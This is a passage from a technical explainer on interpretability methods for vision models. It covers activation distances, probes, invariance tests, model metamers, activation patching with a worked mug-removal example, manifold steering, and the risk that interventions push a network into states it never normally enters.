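3. Later layers use the large difference and make no use of the small one.

### From no change to "the layer ignores hue"

An edit that alters two things at once can leave a layer unchanged because the effects cancel. For example, an ordinary HSV hue shift that makes a red mug more orange also makes it lighter. If a unit's activation rises by 0.3 because of the orange and falls by 0.3 because of the lightness, it stays the same even though the unit responds to hue. Repeating the test with a hue shift that holds lightness constant rules out this cancellation.

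The measure may also miss a small change that matters, because averages and total distances can both hide it. A linear probe is more sensitive. If it can classify the mug as red or orange from the layer's activations, the layer has kept the hue, however small the distance. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the layer has lost the hue, because the layer might store it in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

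Later weights can amplify a relative change as small as 0.03, and the colour can also reach later layers by another route, such as a skip connection. The simplest check is to ask the model what colour the mug is. If its answer changes from "red" to "orange", information about the hue got through this layer or around it.

### From a change to "the layer represents the mug"

Even with controls for the filling and the shadow, removing a red mug also removes a patch of red and an object beside the coffee machine, so a layer that represented only patches of red would change too. The researcher can test this by varying what she removes. If removing a red, a green or a white mug moves the activations in a similar direction, and removing a red apple doesn't, "mug" is a better description of what the layer represents than "red".

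Total distance can mislead because it includes movement along directions that no later layer uses. For example, in a vision transformer that computes its answer from the class token, a change in the last layer's output for the other tokens can't affect the answer, however large it is.

Later layers may also fail to use a difference that is available to them. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten vision-language models 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The models sometimes answered with the usual colour, "yellow". For each object, the researchers measured the distance between the activations for the unusual version and for an ordinary one. If the models answered "yellow" because they had barely encoded the blue, this distance should have been smaller when they made that mistake.

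The average distance was about the same whether a model gave the visible colour or the usual one, with the first average between 0.81 and 1.20 times the second. Predicting individual answers from the distance scored 0.528, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained to identify the visible colour also did almost equally well whichever colour the model gave, so the result doesn't depend only on distance.

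They also compared seven models and found no significant relation between the distance and how often a model answered correctly. This comparison is weaker because they used raw distances, which ranged from 3.8 to 179 and depend on each model's arbitrary scale. That would have made a relation hard to detect.

Whether a layer "represents" the blue in such a case depends partly on how the word is defined. If the layer only has to contain the information, then it represents the blue. If later layers also have to use that information, a measured change in activation can't show whether they do, and the researcher has to intervene in the network to find out.

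### Invariance, insensitivity and equivariance

The relative changes for the two edits, taken together, suggest different descriptions of a layer:

| Hue shift | Mug removed | Likely description |
|---|---|---|
| Small change | Large change | Invariant to this hue shift |
| Small change | Small change | Insensitive, at least to these edits |
| Large, regular change | Large change | Equivariant to hue, and responsive to the mug |
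| Large change | Small change | More responsive to colour than to this object |

Kvinge and colleagues showed how easily insensitivity can be mistaken for invariance. They trained convolutional networks on randomly rotated handwritten digits until every network was more than 98% accurate. They turned each test digit in steps of 45 degrees and measured how far the network's response to each rotation differed from its average over all eight rotations. In the last hidden layer, they divided the result by the typical distance between different pictures, as in relative change. At the output, they used the KL divergence between the probabilities, without dividing it.

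Networks with random weights were less invariant than the trained networks in the hidden layer but far more invariant at the output, where they were more invariant than even networks with rotation built into their design. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network is insensitive to its input. Such a network might give each of the nine digits in the test a probability of about one in nine, whatever the picture. Its output would hardly change if a 3 were rotated or replaced with a 7. The hidden-layer measure avoids mistaking this insensitivity for invariance because it compares the effect of the rotation with the typical distance between the activations for different pictures, and both shrink together.

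They also tested the digit networks on unfamiliar data. In the hidden layer, the trained networks were still more invariant than the random ones, so some of the learned invariance had carried over. But they warn that for pictures from a completely different domain, apparent invariance could be insensitivity. Training on digits doesn't require a network to distinguish a kitchen with a mug from one without, so a researcher could conclude very little from a flat hue curve for the kitchen.

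A more invariant network isn't necessarily a better one. In another experiment, Kvinge and colleagues trained four network designs to classify ships seen from above. Rotation affected the hidden features of networks trained from random weights less than those of networks pretrained on ImageNet, but the pretrained networks tended to be slightly more accurate.

Their method can test whether a layer is invariant to hue, but it can test for equivariance only if the researcher knows in advance how the hidden activations should change. They give colour as a case where this is unknown. It is known in the networks of Lengyel and colleagues, where shifting the hue by 120 degrees makes copies of a filter swap outputs. In an ordinary network, a researcher has to look for regularity in how the activations change, as Sun did by following them through the full range of hues.

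The removal edit is a necessary check on the hue edit. A larger response to the removal isn't enough to show that the network discounts hue in particular, because the removal may have been the larger edit to begin with. The ratio of the removal response to the hue response also has to rise with depth. If the relative changes are 0.05 for the hue shift and 0.5 for the removal at an early layer, and 0.03 and 0.3 at a later one, the network has damped both edits equally. If the later values are 0.03 and 0.6 instead, the ratio has doubled from 10 to 20.

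### Important changes that leave no trace

A layer can respond to the missing mug but not to other changes that matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that made such failures easy to find. Most networks discard information at many layers, but this one discarded it only at the final step, which kept just the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Before that step, the network was invertible, so the picture could be reconstructed exactly from its activations. With a 224-pixel square image, the final step would discard the other 149,528 numbers.

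They took the scores z from one picture and the remaining numbers n from another, and ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z, n)

The new image x* looked like the picture that supplied n, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the picture that supplied z. Jacobsen and colleagues could pair almost any visible content with any set of scores this way. The network was about as accurate as standard networks on ImageNet, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet18. Gradient descent produced similar images for ResNet152, which is not invertible, though the scores matched only approximately.

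Both inferences fail in the invertible network. Its scores can stay the same while the visible content of the picture changes completely. Every change to the picture also alters the activations before the final step, even if it affects only numbers the classifier doesn't use.

Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the standard training objective, which rewards a network for giving the right label but not for using all the evidence for that label. To fix this, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the discarded numbers, while training the network to make that classifier fail. This forces evidence about the label into the scores. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported that training a network to withstand small perturbations can instead increase excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same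 with digits.

#### Model metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for such images in ordinary networks, one layer at a time. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until its activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those of a photograph, and they called the result a model metamer. To count as a match, the two sets of activations had to be much more alike than those for random pairs of training pictures, and the network had to give both images the same label.

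People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise many of those made from early layers, but they did little better than chance (about 6%) on those made from the last layers of all ten standard image classifiers. Many of the last-layer images still looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two networks trained to recognise spoken words.

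Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size didn't. Even after adversarial training, people recognised the late-layer metamers less well than ordinary photographs. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people, which suggests that each network has invariances of its own that the task doesn't require.

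The metamers show that matching activations at a late layer don't guarantee matching content, so a researcher who relies on a flat curve has to limit her claim to the kinds of picture and edit she tried. But no camera would produce these images, so a network could fail this test and still reliably detect a mug in a photograph of a kitchen.

#### Searching for what a unit ignores

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for large image changes that barely affect a single unit's response, without deciding beforehand what kind of change to try. They began with an image that strongly excited one of ResNet50's category units, such as the unit for "cup". They then used an evolutionary search over the 4,096 numbers controlling an image generator to find images that differed as much as possible from the original at an earlier stage of the network but produced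 nearly the same response in the unit.

The images depended on where the search measured the difference. When it maximised the difference in pixels, the images varied mainly in brightness and contrast. They varied mostly in texture when it used a middle layer, and mostly in pose when it used a late layer. A researcher who tests only hue shifts would miss most of these changes.

The invariance was far from perfect. In an adversarially trained ResNet50, the units' responses fell by an average of 34% when the search worked on pixels. A change that does not affect one category unit may still affect others in the same layer, so the method gives weaker evidence than a metamer does that the whole layer has lost the information.

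### Testing use by activation patching

The researcher can use activation patching to test whether later layers use a difference. She runs the network on the original kitchen image and saves the activations, then runs it on the image without the mug. Finally, she repeats the second run, but replaces some of the activations at one layer with the saved ones, lets the network continue from there, and checks whether the answer changes.

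In an invented example, the probability of answering "mug" is 0.90 for the original picture and 0.10 after the removal. It rises to 0.70 when she copies one layer's activations at the mug's position from the original run. The share of the effect restored is

(0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 75%

Copying that layer's activations therefore restores 75% of the effect. This is evidence that later layers use something in those activations, which a relative change of 0.6 couldn't show.

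The percentage alone doesn't show how much a layer contributes. If she had copied the whole layer, and nothing bypassed it, the rest of the network would have received exactly what it received for the original picture, so the probability would have returned to 0.90 whatever the layer did. The percentages for different layers needn't add up to 100%, because the same information passes through one layer after another.

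The restored share also depends on whether it is calculated from probabilities or raw scores. Some studies of vision-language models use raw scores. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) subtracts the score of an incorrect answer from that of the correct one, and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the difference between the scores for two colours. If "mug" and "no mug" were the only possible answers in the invented example, the score difference would be 2.2 for the original, −2.2 after the removal and 0.85 after patching, so the restored share would be 69% instead of 75%.

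Copying activations in the opposite direction can give a different result. Suppose that two groups of units both encode the presence of a mug, and that either group is enough for the network to answer "mug". Copying one group's original activations into the run without the mug fully restores that answer. But copying the same group's no-mug activations into the original run changes nothing, because the other group is still enough to produce the answer. A researcher who tried only the second experiment would wrongly conclude that later layers don't use the group.

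Patching is harder to apply to the hue shift because the shift may barely change the output. If the probability of "mug" falls only from 0.90 to 0.89, a patch that raises it by 0.005 counts as restoring 50% of the loss. It makes more sense to copy activations from the recoloured kitchen into the original run twice, once when asking the model what the object is and once when asking its colour. If the model still answers "mug" to the first question but switches from "red" to "orange" on the second, later layers use the difference only when answering the question about colour.

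Wang and colleagues combined edits with patching, using only pictures where the model answered correctly before the edit and the edit changed its answer. This guarantees an effect to restore, but it excludes every picture in which the model failed to respond to the edit, so the results describe how successful detection works. In the two models they examined, patching pointed to layers 5 to 10 for objects and layers 9 to 15 for attributes and relations.

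#### A missing rectangle

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used patching to study object removal. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a blank background, which it did perfectly. Each shape filled whole image patches, so every token covered either an object or empty space. When they removed a rectangle from a picture that also contained a square, the network's answer fell from 2 to 1.

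Copying the rectangle's tokens from the original run brought the answer back to 2, but only in early layers. In middle layers, copying the square's token had this effect, even though the square was the same in both pictures. By then, the square's token evidently carried information about the total. Copying the class token worked only in the last layers.

Probes could decode the count from the class token with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, well before patching that token had any effect. In the last layers, probes could also decode the count from the objects' tokens, even though patching those tokens no longer changed anything. This is partly because the network is designed to compute its answer from the class token, and by then the other tokens have little or no opportunity left to influence it.

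Other pairs of pictures, 20 in all, showed the same patterns, but patching didn't always restore the full count. When the original had three objects and the edited version had only the rectangle, copying the rectangle's tokens from the original raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. These results suggest that in the kitchen example, a researcher who examines only the mug's position may miss the difference that the answer depends on, because after a few layers it may be in the kettle's tokens.

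#### Where the answer forms

In vision-language models, too, the tokens where patching affects the output change with depth. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) edited part of a picture so that three models changed their verdict on whether something was safe. In early layers, patching the tokens for the edited region restored much of the original verdict, though usually not all of it. This effect faded to almost nothing in later layers. Patching the last token, from which the model produces its answer, then became effective quite suddenly, around layer 18 in InternVL3-8B and layer 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

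This probably explains why patching almost never changed the answer in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' blue-banana experiment. Replacing the last token's activations with those from the yellow banana switched the answer to the usual colour in only 0 to 1% of cases, and they concluded that this standard method fails for vision-language models. But they patched only one layer per model, chosen based on where the visible colour began to overtake the usual one. In most models that layer was no later than about two-thirds of the way through, so the answer may not have reached the last token yet.

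Patching every token at the same layer switched 60 to 84% of the answers. This is less informative than patching the image and text tokens separately, because replacing everything makes the rest of the model process the yellow banana. Patching only the image tokens switched 51 to 84% of the answers, and patching only the text tokens switched 0 to 2%, so at these layers the colour that the models used was still almost entirely in the image tokens.

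### Varying one factor and then steering it

Patching copies activations that the network has already produced. A stronger test of whether a layer represents a factor is to set that factor to a chosen value and check whether the output changes to match. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this for an object's position. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, gives a plainer account in *The World Inside Neural Networks*.

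Researchers trained a small network on a simple simulation of a car driving up and down the sides of a valley. The network predicts the next picture of the scene from the current picture and an action, such as accelerating left. Its encoder turns each picture into 64 numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for many positions of the car, averaged them within short stretches of the valley and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Neighbouring positions lay next to each other along the curve.

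Up to this point, they had only observed a regular change in activations. They then replaced the encoder's output with 20 successive points on the curve, and the car in the predicted pictures moved smoothly up the hill. When they followed a straight line between the same endpoints instead, the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination. The straight line had left the curve and passed through combinations of activations that no real picture produces.

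The predicted pictures are good evidence that the rest of the network uses the curve as a record of position. In the same experiment, the researchers also compared distances along the curve with distances between the network's "beliefs" about position. This is weaker support, because they calculated those beliefs from the same 64 numbers, so some agreement was inevitable. The pictures in Goodfire's interactive demonstration aren't independent evidence either, because the program makes each one by blending the 20 nearest real frames. A blurred frame there means only that no real state is close by.

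The same procedure might work for hue. If the activations for a mug trace a loop as its hue moves around the colour wheel, a researcher could shift them along the loop and check which colour the model reports. A straight line from red to cyan would pass through the middle of the loop, where activations may not represent a mug of any colour.

*Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, a student project by Bunnapradist, trained a ResNet-18 to sort pictures of coloured shapes into three invented categories. Each category had its own background colour and its own pair of shapes. The project then swapped one feature at a time and searched for directions in the activations that would change the network's answer to match the swap. This succeeded for 95% of the swaps in background colour, 76% in shape colour and 68% in shape type. The network had apparently learned to rely mainly on the background,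 which was enough to identify every category in its training data.

### States the network never enters

The straight line in the car experiment illustrates a general objection to interventions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching and steering often push a network into states it never enters on its own. Its behaviour in those states may reveal little about how it normally works.

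Copying part of one normal activation into another can produce an activation outside the normal range. Suppose a layer has two units, and its normal activations all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge. Copying the second number from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, at 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of this kind eventually leaves the normal range unless the normal activations form a box aligned with the units. They also measured departures from normal activations with three widely used intervention methods.

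An unusual activation doesn't always affect a claim about the network's output. If a change lies entirely in a direction that the next layer's weights cancel, the rest of the network receives the same input as it would have without the change.

Other changes to activations are harmful because they activate dormant parts of the network. Grant and colleagues build a small network with three rectified units. It assigns an input to class A if the units' sum is above zero and to class B otherwise. They then try to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes to B's activations.

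| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, example 1, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, example 2, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds both times. But in B's first example, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is off for every normal input. A researcher who looked only at the network's answer would think she had found how it recognises class A, when she had switched on a unit that it never uses for that purpose.

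The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes, so testing the intervention in a single context could easily miss it. An extended version of the same network has another input that represents context. The altered state gives the answer A while that input is below 0.75, but a third answer, C, above 0.75. No normal state gives C while the context input is below 1.

The objection applies to the mug. Copying the mug's tokens into the run without it puts tokens from a kitchen with a mug next to tokens from a kitchen without one. Attention may already have spread information about the mug's presence or absence to the tokens for the counter and the kettle, so the two sets may conflict. The restored 75% could partly reflect how the network handles that conflict.

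Grant and colleagues don't conclude that interventions are useless. How much a departure from normal activations matters depends on the claim being tested. The hybrid can show that the copied activations are able to make the network answer "mug", but it is weaker evidence that the network normally recognises mugs this way.

They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from normal ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts. For the mug, this would mean testing the patch with several kitchens and several questions, and checking whether it switches on units that stay off for ordinary pictures. They also trained one method to keep its altered activations closer to normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the departures without making the interventions less successful. They still have no reliable way to tell which of the remaining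 departures are harmful.
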